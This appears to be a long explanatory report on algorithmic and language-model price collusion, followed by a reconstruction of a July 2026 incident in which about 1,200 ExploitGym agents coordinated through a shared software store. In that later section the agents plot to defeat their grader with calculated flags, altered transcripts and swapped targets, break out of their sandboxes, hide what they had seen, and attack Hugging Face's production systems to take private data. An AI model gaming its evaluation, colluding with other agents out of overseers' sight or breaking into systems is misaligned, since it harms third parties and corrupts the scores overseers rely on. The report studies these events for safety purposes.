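den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined the inner workings of the algorithm and saw "no immediate reason for alarm". The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* puts the objection more sharply: Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to what the firm wants. The discount factor alone gives an idea of the difficulty. With a weight of 0.95 on the next round, a profit 100 rounds away counts for 0.6% of the same profit today, and a profit 850,000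 rounds away counts for nothing. A firm with those preferences would not pay for the lesson. den Boer and colleagues also object that the simulated competitors are committed to using the same algorithm, which real rivals would have to choose separately.

The objection about learning time has partial answers. Profits start to rise well before learning is complete. Firms can also train a program in a simulation before using it with customers, although it will then meet rivals it has not trained with. Calvano and colleagues tested this by splitting up pairs whose behavior had settled and matching each program with one it had not trained with. Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of the coordination was specific to the original pair. Δ then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time. In their 2023 note, Calvano and colleagues also cite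 work by Frick on a type of algorithm that learns to collude much more quickly than Q-learning, still without supervision. Language models need no training on the particular market, as Garra (2026) points out in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*.

The objection about identical algorithms is harder to answer. The 2020 experiments varied the learning and exploration settings between rivals, but all the rivals used Q-learning, and Calvano and colleagues list diversity among algorithms as an open question. Small changes in the market's rules also matter. In Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021), firms take turns setting prices. Their programs can converge on collusive equilibria when few prices are available. With more prices, they increasingly end up in cycles that still keep prices above the competitive level.

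### High prices by mistake

Other critics accept that the programs reach high prices but doubt that punishment is the reason. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, built a market in which the programs cannot punish each other, because they have no memory of past prices and give no weight to future profit. Two firms with a unit cost of 2 sell identical goods, and customers buy from whichever is cheaper, up to a price of 10. Competition should bring the price down to 2.03 or 2.13, the two lowest prices above cost that the programs can choose.

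Asker and colleagues varied only how the programs learn. Under asynchronous updating, as in ordinary Q-learning, a program revises only its estimate for the price it charged. Under synchronous updating, it also revises its estimates for prices it did not charge, by calculating what they would have earned. One version used exact information about demand, and another used only the assumption that a higher price never attracts more customers. They ran each version 100 times.

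| How the program updates | Lowest final price | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous | 5.06 | 8.34 | 10.00 |
| Synchronous, demand known exactly | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Synchronous, knows only that demand slopes down | 2.03 | 2.13 | 3.84 |

The asynchronous programs fail to undercut each other because of how they explore. Their profit estimates start far too high, above even the monopoly profit, so each price they try earns less than estimated and they move on to another. When the rival is cheaper, a price earns nothing and its estimate falls further. Eventually both programs happen to charge the same price, split the market and each earn more than their current estimate for any other price, so they stay there. In one run this happened at 8.89, which gave each firm a profit of about 3.4. Undercutting by one step would have earned about 6.8, but both programs' estimates for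 that price were out of date and too low to make them try it again.

No threat keeps these prices high, so the programs are not colluding by the definition used here, but customers would still pay four times the competitive price.

In a longer study, *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (2023), Asker and colleagues found that the effect shrinks as the number of firms grows. The asynchronous programs ended above the competitive price in every run with two firms, in 71.5% of runs with three, 19.9% with four and 0.1% with ten. Adding random experiments helped, but even with the most frequent experiments they tried, the median price was 4.15, about twice the competitive level.

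Calvano and colleagues replied in 2023 by testing both ways of exploring in the same kind of market, with a cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. Memoryless programs that started with inflated estimates, as in Asker and colleagues' work, again settled well above cost. Those that started with neutral estimates and explored at random nearly always converged on 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Programs that could remember the last round and explored at random priced competitively if they put little weight on future profit, but earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit if they put enough weight on it. The forced-cut test showed that punishment supported those high prices, but not the ones that inflated estimates had produced without memory or patience.

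This reply is consistent with the finding that experiments fail to cure the problem, because Asker and colleagues added experiments but kept the inflated estimates, whereas Calvano and colleagues removed the inflation. It refutes the charge that the high prices in the 2020 result were simply errors. It also confirms that a high price alone is very weak evidence of coordination, since a seemingly minor choice about starting values can produce one.

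Better learning does not fully solve the problem. Asker and colleagues find that once the programs can remember prices and care about the future, even exact synchronous updating leads to prices above the competitive level, though markedly lower than those under asynchronous updating. They attribute part of the increase to the threat of lower future profits. But after comparing these runs with others in which prices cannot depend on the past, they conclude that a significant part of the increase has nothing to do with punishment.

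Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reached a similar diagnosis for algorithms that operate batteries. The algorithms quickly arrived at decisions that looked collusive, possibly because of imperfect exploration rather than great sophistication. The follow-up *Collusion by mistake* (Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov) shows in simulations that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit the seemingly collusive ones, so progress in algorithms may lower prices in some situations.

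Whether that hope applies to the programs in the 2020 study depends on how much profit they miss. Calvano and colleagues calculated what each program could have earned with the best possible reply to its rival's final strategy. In half of the sessions both programs were playing such a reply, and on average programs earned only 0.2% less than they could have. A cleverer opponent would therefore gain almost nothing from a program that has finished learning. It might gain a good deal from one that is still learning, though Calvano and colleagues leave that question open. In real markets, a program may never have time to finish learning.

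### German petrol stations

Simulations cannot settle how pricing software behaves when real firms use it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied Germany's retail petrol market, where such software became widely available in 2017.

They had no list of the stations that bought the software, so they looked for structural breaks, dates when a station's pricing changed abruptly, in several markers of algorithmic pricing. Most of the breaks fell around the time the software spread, which is some reassurance that the method detects adoption.

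A second difficulty is that stations do not adopt at random. A station may be more likely to buy new software if it expects its margins to rise or fears they will fall. The researchers therefore used adoption by the brand's headquarters as an instrument, a source of variation in adoption that should not depend on conditions at the individual station. This works only if headquarters did not change anything else that affects margins at the same time.

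Adopting pricing algorithms raised stations' margins. According to Clark and Ershov (2023), who summarised the study before its publication, the increase was larger in competitive markets. A 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only at stations that had a competitor and, where there were exactly two stations, only if both adopted. One working-paper version puts the increase when both adopted at 28%. That figure is provisional, and it refers to the margin, which is a small part of the pump price. If a station kept 8 cents of the €1.40 it charged per litre, a 28% increase would add a little over 2 cents.

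Where margins rose is more informative than how much they rose. They rose only when both competing stations adopted the software, which points to an interaction between the programs. If the software simply helped stations to read demand, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors and at stations whose rival still set its prices by hand.

The German data do not show how the pricing programs interacted, because nobody forced a station to cut its price and observed how its rivals responded, and the researchers could not inspect the software. Calvano and colleagues noted in 2023 that field studies of this sort typically cannot identify the mechanism behind high prices. Two programs that punish each other's price cuts would fit the data, and so might two programs that have each failed to learn that a cut would be profitable. Clark and Ershov also discuss hub-and-spoke arrangements,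 in which coordination would come from the rivals' common software supplier rather than from anything the programs had learned.

### From profits to shared graders

The pricing results apply more directly to agents scored relative to one another than to agents scored separately. Each pricing program tries to raise its own profit, as a separately scored agent tries to raise its own score, but it can gain by cutting its price and taking customers from a rival. Contestants under relative scoring also have a reason to break a pact. Agents that share a cheat on a separately scored test such as ExploitGym give up nothing by sharing it, so they have little need for threats.

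The harm also falls on different people. When pricing programs collude, they harm customers. The firms want to maximise profit, and their measure of it is accurate, since a program credited with 0.32 per customer has earned that amount. When agents defeat a shared grader, the score is false, and this harms whoever relies on it. A more accurate grader would prevent some of that harm, whereas more accurate accounts would not help customers who have overpaid for petrol. A designer also wants to know when agents have fooled the grader, while a firm may be content not to ask why its margins have risen.

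The finding that coordination requires little still applies to AI agents. Calvano and colleagues' programs had no language, no instructions to cooperate and no model of each other. They needed to see what the other had done last, give weight to later rounds and keep the same partner. People who run a group of AI agents can often restrict all three, by limiting what agents see of each other's work, clearing their memories or reshuffling the groups. The steep fall in Δ among rematched pairs suggests that reshuffling might be effective, at least for a while. It would probably be less effective with copies of one language model because, unlike separately trained tables, the copies share the same habits and bring them to every new pairing.

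The forced-cut test also carries over. An overseer who suspects two agents of approving each other's work could make one start rejecting the other's work and see whether the other retaliates. Retaliation would be good evidence of a bargain, but a lack of it would not clear the agents, because collusion of the kind in *PROVE* needs no threat of punishment.

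## Do language-model agents keep prices high or split markets without being told to?

In simulated markets, language-model agents often keep prices high and split markets, usually within a few hundred rounds and without being told to collude. How much they do this depends on how their instructions are worded, what they can see of their rivals and which model is used.

Unlike a Q-learning agent, a language model doesn't need long training in the particular market. Its owner sets its goal in ordinary words, so a change of phrasing can change the price. It also writes down its plans and reasons, which researchers can read and alter to see what happens.

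### One market, two prompts

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put GPT-4 into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. The market has two firms, a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Each firm has its own agent, which sets the firm's price in each of 300 rounds. The agent is given both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, and the notes it wrote for itself in the previous round. It isn't told the demand formula or that its competitor is a program, and it can't send messages. The researchers chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of the five models they tried that found the best price when it had the market to itself.

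The study compared two prompts. Both told the agent that its top priority was to maximise the user's long-run profit. The profit prompt added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars.

Both prompts, each tested in 21 runs, led to prices above the competitive level in the last 50 rounds. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69 and each firm's profit was 55% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. With the profit prompt, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level.

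When the researchers asked fresh agents whether a price below the competitor's usually sells more, they answered yes 20 times out of 20 under either prompt, so the undercutting prompt did not work by giving the agents new information. Garra, who studies ways to reduce such collusion, considers the contrast between the prompts one of the most important findings. A firm could raise its prices considerably, perhaps without realising it, by editing a sentence that looks harmless to a regulator.

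Fish and colleagues found the same sensitivity to wording in auctions. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item that is worth $v$ to each of them, and the higher bidder wins and pays its bid. Competition should push both bids up to $v$ and leave no profit. Agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments often bid well below $v$ and earned $0.115v$ per round on average, a little under a quarter of the $0.5v$ each would earn if both bid nothing and won half the time. Agents reminded instead that higher bids win more often earned only $0.006v$.

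Much of this evidence is old. The main GPT-4 runs date from December 2023 and January 2024, and the auctions from March 2024. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the profit prompt with GPT-5.2, a model released two months earlier. Prices averaged 1.79, and profits averaged 43% of the way to the monopoly level. The GPT-5.2 agents therefore also kept prices high, although they profited less from doing so than GPT-4 had. The researchers did not rerun the undercutting prompt, so the evidence for a difference between the prompts still comes only from GPT-4.

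### Notes about price wars

The GPT-4 agents' plans suggest that they kept prices high to avoid price wars. Of 88,419 sentences in the plans, 239 mention a price war, and 221 of those are closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Agents with the profit prompt wrote 60% of the 221.

A model's stated reasons may have little to do with its behaviour, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the notes affect the price. They rewound each run to an early round, replaced the agent's plans with one sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes and let it choose its next price. Over 3,024 trials, the price was on average 0.039 higher than in the original run. When they inserted sentences that recommended undercutting instead, the price was 0.038 lower. They erased the other notes in both experiments, so erasure alone cannot explain why the prices moved in opposite directions.

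This is good evidence that the notes influence the price, but weaker evidence that concern about price wars explains the collusion. The effect is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, and fewer than three sentences in a thousand mention price wars. Fish and colleagues claim only that the concern contributes to the collusion. The implanted warning had a larger effect on agents with the undercutting prompt than on those with the profit prompt (0.058 against 0.020), and they infer that agents with the profit prompt were already inclined to avoid price wars without writing about them.

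The prices themselves show only mild retaliation. With the profit prompt, when the competitor's price fell by 0.10, the agent's own price fell by about 0.01 in the next round. With the undercutting prompt, it fell by about 0.002, which was barely distinguishable from zero.

A response this weak probably could not deter an agent from undercutting. Suppose both agents charge 1.80 and one permanently cuts its price to 1.61. If the profit-prompt estimates held for a cut of this size, the other agent's price would eventually fall by only about 0.04, and the undercutter would earn about 6% more in every round than before. However, the estimates come from ordinary play, and the agents might respond more harshly to a large cut. In a separate test, one agent had the profit prompt and the other had the undercutting prompt. Both prices stayed above the competitive level, but the agent with the undercutting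 prompt charged less than its rival and earned more.

### Splitting two products

Firms can also collude by dividing a market between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two agents, each acting as a firm, choose how much of two products to make, which economists call Cournot competition. The price of each product is $100 - Q/2$, where $Q$ is the two firms' combined output of that product. In the main version, Firm 1 makes product A for 40 a unit and product B for 50, and Firm 2's costs are reversed.

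If both firms sell both products and each chooses its most profitable quantities given the other's, then in each market the low-cost firm makes 46.7 units, the high-cost firm makes 26.7, and the price is 63.3. Each firm earns 1,089 on its cheaper product and 356 on the other, or 1,444 in total. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, it produces 60 units, the price rises to 70, and it earns $30 \times 60 = 1{,}800$. Each firm gives up 356 in one market but gains 711 in the other because its rival has left.

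Part of this gain is harmless, because the cheaper producer now makes every unit. But even if both firms had the same cost of 50 per unit, specialisation would raise each firm's profit from 1,111 to 1,250, entirely at the customers' expense.

The arrangement does leave a temptation. In the version with different costs, a firm that returned to its rival's product could sell 20 units there and earn an extra 200 in that round, while costing the rival 600. If this ended the split for good, the condition from the two-shop example would give a threshold of

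$$\delta \ge \frac{2{,}000 - 1{,}800}{2{,}000 - 1{,}444} \approx 0.36,$$

so even fairly impatient firms could sustain it.

Lin and colleagues ran pairs of identical models for 50 rounds, without telling the agents when the game would end. In one representative run with GPT-4.1, the agents split the products completely. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, fell to 73% of its competitive level, compared with 67% under two monopolists. Many of the six models divided the markets, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt consumers, so specialisation alone does not prove collusion. This is early evidence, as the study first appeared in 2024 and its current text reports mostly models from 2025.

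The agents never returned to a product they had given up. They may have expected retaliation, as Lin and colleagues infer, or they may have just kept following their old plans. Forcing one agent to return and observing how the other responds would help distinguish these explanations.

### What breaks the pattern

Fish and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues, mostly matched an agent with a copy of itself, but real competitors are likely to differ. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the agents one feature at a time in the market Fish and colleagues used. Their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. The prompt set the weight on the next round at 0.95 for "patient" agents and 0 for "short-sighted" ones. Each average below comes from ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

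| Agents in the market | Competitive price | Average price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.47 | 1.80 | +22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.47 | 1.62 | +10% |
| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | 1.47 | 1.58 | +7% |
| One patient, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.47 | 1.58 | +8% |
| One patient, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 1.47 | 1.51 | +2% |
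| Two patient, one on a smaller model | 1.47 | 1.78 | +21% |
| Three patient agents | 1.37 | 2.00 | +46% |
| Four patient agents | 1.33 | 1.63 | +23% |
| Five patient agents | 1.31 | 1.51 | +15% |

Keppo and colleagues compare every market with the two-seller competitive price of 1.47, and so report that five sellers priced only 3% above the benchmark. But the competitive price falls as sellers join, so the table uses the prices that their own demand formula gives for three, four and five sellers. Five agents still charged about 15% above the competitive price for five sellers, although their prices never settled. Three agents reached exactly the price that a monopolist with three products would choose, but they may have settled on it only because it is a round number.

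Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when agents differ in patience, information or type of algorithm, but not when they differ only in model size. This is less reassuring in light of their rerun with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, where differences in patience and information again lowered the price but left it above the monopoly price of 1.92. The price averaged 2.31 with two patient agents. It fell to 2.00 when a patient agent was paired with a short-sighted one, and to 2.09 when one agent could not observe its rival.

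An instruction to be impatient may also need to be blunt to change prices. Fish and colleagues added a statement to their undercutting prompt that profit is always preferable sooner rather than later. The average price hardly moved, and the agents' plans became 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. Mentioning the future may have drawn more attention to it, even though the prompt played it down.

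In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), the information agents receive seems to affect prices most. Competition in the paper's main market is harsher than in the earlier one, because the firms' goods are identical and every customer buys from the cheaper firm. In one set-up, agents running on Gemini 3 Flash saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, and set a price every round. They kept prices high, and consumers received only 15% of the available surplus. In the other set-up, agents on the same model saw only a summary of their own results. Every 25 or 50 rounds they issued a set of probabilities, which a program used to draw their prices. Prices fell close to cost, and consumers received 95% of the surplus.

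Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in the market that Fish and colleagues had used, to find out which difference mattered. Agents that issued probabilities still charged about the monopoly price. Either hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history roughly halved the gap between the price and the competitive level. With all the changes combined, the price was 13% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

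Hiding rivals' prices does not reliably keep prices low, however. When Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that could see its rival's prices with one that couldn't, the second agent inferred from its own sales that high prices were still profitable and raised its prices too. Adding rivals did not always help either. In the market with identical goods, three agents with full histories cycled between high and low prices, while four settled at the highest price that customers would pay. Each of these mixed and larger markets was run only once, so the results are weaker evidence than the ten-run averages of Keppo and colleagues, but they show that adding a fourth seller does not guarantee competition.

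### Textbook advice or strategy?

Language models have presumably read a good deal of business advice against starting price wars. Two agents that each followed this advice would both charge high prices even if neither responded to the other. This would not be collusion, because the agents would not be coordinating. Keppo and colleagues leave open whether agents are coordinating or just following such advice, on the grounds that customers lose the same amount either way. The difference matters more for agents with a shared grader, because advice about price wars would not help them defeat the grader, whereas a general ability to respond to one another might.

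GPT-5-mini's prices support the objection. When both agents charge 2.31, the demand formula gives each a profit of about 0.24 per potential customer, barely above the 0.22 they would earn under competition. Either could have more than doubled its profit in the next round by cutting its price to about 1.75. Short-sighted agents on the same model charged only 1.05, although raising the price to about 1.33 would have more than tripled their profit. The model seems to have treated patience as an instruction to charge a lot and impatience as an instruction to undercut, without calculating which price would earn the most.

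Other results are hard to explain as recitation. In one of Keppo and colleagues' runs with DeepSeek, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices kept its own price at 1.60. The better-informed agent noted that this price was stable and settled at 1.55, very close to the most profitable reply of about 1.53. An agent just repeating advice to avoid price wars would have had no reason to undercut its rival this way.

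Bichler and colleagues paired an agent with a simple program that raised its price one step after a round with a sale and lowered it one step after a round without one. From round 3, the agent matched the program's price, so the two shared the customers and the program kept raising its price until both reached the maximum in round 21. Against a faster-learning program that priced just below it, an agent gave up its high price after about 200 rounds. These are also single runs, but the agents were clearly adjusting to what their rivals did.

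The agents therefore respond to each other, at least in some settings, but it remains unproven that they keep prices high because they expect a response. Two variants of the forced-cut test used on Q-learning programs could settle this. In the first, an experimenter takes two agents that have settled at 1.80 and forces one to cut its price to 1.61, which raises its profit by 11% for that round. If the other agent retaliates strongly enough to wipe out the gain, undercutting is unprofitable. In the second, the experimenter restarts from the same point but replaces the other agent with a program that always charges 1.80. If the remaining agent was holding its price because it expected retaliation, it should discover, given time to experiment, that cuts now go unpunished, and should settle near 1.61. If it was following general advice, it should stay near 1.80.

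Researchers should then repeat both tests with the market disguised as an abstract number game that has the same payoffs and doesn't mention prices or competitors. If the agents cooperate only when the game looks like a market, they are probably drawing on training text about markets. Fish and colleagues' method of rewinding a run would make such tests fairly easy. Bichler and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not test whether an agent could gain by deviating while its rivals continue to respond, and leave that to later work.

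## How did about 1,200 separately scored agents come to work together against their grader?

Most of the agents that worked together in July 2026 had unsolvable tasks, and they shared a mistaken belief about how the grader worked. They all needed a way to make a false answer look honest, and once they could exchange messages, they looked for one together. Most could hope to benefit from the search, but some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest, which is harder to explain.

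On 26 August 2026, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a detailed reconstruction of what the agents did, based on the agents' messages and written reasoning. OpenAI published its own detailed technical report the same day, which also covers how it trained the models.

### Tasks with no solution

Each ExploitGym task gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to exploit the flaw to reach a hidden string of data, the flag, and submit it as proof. The instructions allow only that flaw and warn that any other approach will fail. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30–40% of the programs the flaw can't be used to reach the flag. They did not intend this, but it is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is useful to an attacker.

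OpenAI checked its results and found 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) that no model had ever answered correctly. (Both figures can be right if models sometimes passed an impossible task by a forbidden route.) Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among these 198. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as one of the others.

OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block hacking and gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its customers get. Many agents ran for days. Those with harder tasks or larger budgets were more likely to end up on the message board.

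Even so, most agents never took part. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the 1,200 participants were at most 6% of those OpenAI launched. About 95% of the agents in the later attack ran on an internal research model OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which is publicly available.

### How the agents found one another

OpenAI had put each agent in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. But the agents all installed software from the same internal store, where each could see traces of what the others had fetched and leave text for them to find.

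Agents had been leaving each other notes since May. On 12 May, according to OpenAI, an agent in training could not get a file, so it left a note asking any other agent that found the file to upload it. The next day other agents discovered such notes and began to write their own. On 27 June OpenAI's staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic brought the store down. OpenAI switched to a new store on 6 July, which erased the old messages, and restarted the evaluations the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents the earlier escapes from the test environment as signals that the company missed or failed to act on.

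The main message board of the July incident began late on 8 July, when an agent that named itself PHASEONE10841 posted a short request for ideas. It had decided that its task was impossible and noticed that other agents were using the same store. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By the end of 13 July, agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 37,000 of the messages contained information or ideas, and about 19,000 contained questions or requests.

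### A check that did not exist

METR notes in a summary of the investigation that the agents took only about four hours to find a method that would have worked. They worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any agent could calculate the correct flag for its task without exploiting anything. One agent that had extracted its real flag confirmed that it matched the calculated one.

They went further because they expected the grader to detect this. They had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a language model would read each transcript and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They thought it would look for the first place where the flag appeared. Agents on the board therefore called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its calculated flag, and they sometimes warned newcomers not to look at theirs. But OpenAI had set up no such check, so a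 poisoned agent could have submitted its calculated flag and passed.

The mistake was reasonable, since the instructions contained exactly this threat. It was also hard to correct, because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer. An agent that passed with a calculated flag could not tell the others. Meanwhile the belief spread through the board, and the founder's notes to later agents described the grader as strict. METR did not closely examine the agents' final submissions, so it is unknown how many used a calculated flag anyway and passed.

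### Dividing the work

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and let it take over the research. The new agent was poisoned too, so it believed it needed ways to stage an honest-looking success and to hide what it had already seen. It decided to delegate rather than "own everything", and became the board's main coordinator.

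The coordinator assigned agents to three lines of work. Some tried to change the target by replacing an impossible program with a solvable one. They built solvable versions of many targets but never got the evaluation to use one, and OpenAI likewise found no evidence that any had run. Others tried to change the records. METR found small alterations, apparently tests, in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, whereas OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. A third group tried to influence the grading itself. Success would have solved both of the coordinator's problems, but by 13 July the agents had learned only a little about how OpenAI ran the grader.

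METR estimates that the coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share was nearer 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July, as other organisers became busier. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work from it, directly or through another agent. The sample is small, so this result is compatible with anything from about 17% to 48% of all the agents. The coordinator was influential but did not command the group, since most assignments came from other agents and agents often picked a job for themselves when they arrived.

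The agents adopted conventions for managing what they shared. A shared file or project had an "owner", and an agent could use a HOLD to ask others to leave something alone or a VETO to block a proposal. In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore the file because only the owner was allowed to write there. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and put the file back when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

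These conventions did not always work. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another found that somebody had overwritten its files despite a HOLD. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one of them acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Agents could also use the board to restrain each other. One asked the other agents, not anyone at OpenAI, for permission to email a researcher for access to a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent obeyed.

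METR could not determine how much of this coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. Trying to predict when their computing environments would restart, for example, was a distraction. One agent announced a pattern after a single wave of restarts, and others soon showed it to be wrong. Another agent later made a similar mistake and persuaded other agents to rush their plans for a wave that did not come.

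### Self-risking experiments

Grading began only after an agent's run had ended, so an agent working alone could not study the grader in action. Members of a group could, if one of them arranged for information to reach the others after it had finished. An agent proposed this on 9 July, and several agents near the end of their budgets tried it. Some set off false alarms and apologised to the board, but a few showed that the idea could work.

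The agent that had proposed the experiment then decided not to run its own. It was over 90% confident in the calculated flag and thought the experiment would help only in the remaining cases, which it put at under 5%. It estimated the risk to its own task at more than 10%, perhaps more than 20%, and cancelled the experiment minutes before submitting.

The coordinator later revived the project. It assigned long-running agents as recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to take part. None of the experiments on 10 July seems to have produced a message from the grader. Several other agents helped one recruit prepare, and early on 11 July it sent back the beginning of the command that OpenAI used to run the grader.

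Other experiments put the agent's task at risk more directly. An agent had to disable its own target to find out whether a solvable one would replace it, and it could not recover the original if the attempt failed. One volunteer received permission on condition that it accepted "permadeath". Another agent tried to force a restart of its environment and went silent. Within about ten minutes, the others concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

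Recruiters could be insistent. One agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A second agent told the first that it was poisoned and so had no score to lose, and that the result would help hundreds of others. The first agent wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but concluded, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice". METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

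The recruiter's argument relied on the board's mistake about the grader. A poisoned agent could still pass, so an agent that wrecked its own run gave up its chance to pass while believing it gave up nothing.

METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. These included the solvable targets, the information about the grader, shared tools for reaching the internet, and administrator access to the software store. The case is strongest for the experiments on the grader, which no single agent could have run for its own benefit. For the other milestones, the claim rests on METR's untested judgement of how difficult they were.

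In the period METR studied, the group did not find a general way past the grader it imagined. It may have run out of time. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, for reasons METR could not establish. By then or soon afterwards, all eleven agents that METR ranked as the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face had stopped.

### Why agents joined the attack on Hugging Face

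Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and took private data and code. They were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the grader worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, though some may have done so only briefly.

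METR's investigators had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 participants that joined during the peak hour and tag every reason they found.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, its code, or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
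| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the agent's target | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group, or reciprocity | 21 |

The average agent received 3.7 tags, so any one tag is weak evidence of its motive. When the investigators asked for a single main motive, about 60% of the agents were classified as wanting to understand the grader or get its code, and about 30% as wanting task solutions or records of other runs. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

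OpenAI describes a different motive, saying the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Fortune (2026) had reported much the same in July, before METR's findings appeared. The difference affects how to understand the agents' cooperation, because a solution to one task helps only the agents that have that task, while information about the grader helps them all. METR's account fits the rest of the evidence better, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. But the table shows that most agents hoped for both, and METR found the two motives hard to separate because records of other runs could serve either purpose.

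Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched all the transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

The investigators noticed no agents free-riding by concentrating on their own tasks while urging others to do the work that helped everyone. Agents did prefer work that would also help with their own tasks. A very small minority of the messages explicitly offered help in return for help.

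This is weaker evidence of generosity than it may seem, because the investigators' transcripts came from agents that had used the message board and excluded those that ignored it. The investigators may also have missed an agent that copied a useful file and returned to its own task, since they describe free-riding as a more active attempt to steer the work of others.

### Four explanations

An agent might have cooperated because it expected to benefit, and this explanation fits most of what happened on the board. Agents with different unsolvable tasks faced what they took to be the same obstacle, and a method that worked for one could be used by the others. Separate scoring gave them no reason to compete. The coordinator's own position also influenced its priorities. Because it was poisoned, it devoted a larger share of its assignments to changing records than the board as a whole did.

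The experiments on the grader could help only the agents left behind, so self-interest does not explain why agents volunteered to run them. Many of the volunteers were about to stop, so the prospect of future favours does not explain it either. Some said they had nothing to gain. One wrote that the information was "not useful to us, but shared pool", and added it to the pool anyway.

Those agents may have helped because they had little left to lose. Recruiters looked for agents with small remaining budgets and stressed that poisoned agents had no score to protect. One poisoned agent had a very large budget left and worried about giving it up, but agreed to end its run early after reasoning that its utility was "maybe already near zero". The agent that cancelled its experiment on the grader still expected to pass and judged the risk too high, which also fits this explanation.

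The agents had little to lose by helping, which explains why they did not refuse but gives them no reason to volunteer. They could have spent their last hours on their own tasks or stopped. They must have given some weight to the other agents' success or to the requests themselves, though a very small weight could have been enough, as in the earlier public-good example.

Most of the agents ran on the same model, and their similarity probably helped them find and understand one another. Agents started two boards in the same store within hours of each other on 8 July, and the founder of the second apparently didn't know about the first. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart. METR often saw agents understand messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own, and suggests that similar models with similar tasks already shared the missing context. Similarity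 also had a drawback, since the coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts".

It is less clear that being copies made the agents generous. In the reasoning that METR quotes, agents mention fairness, promises, obedience to the "collective" and the number of others who would benefit, but they do not rely on the idea that copies will all choose alike. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part, so the group did not depend on every member having the same weights.

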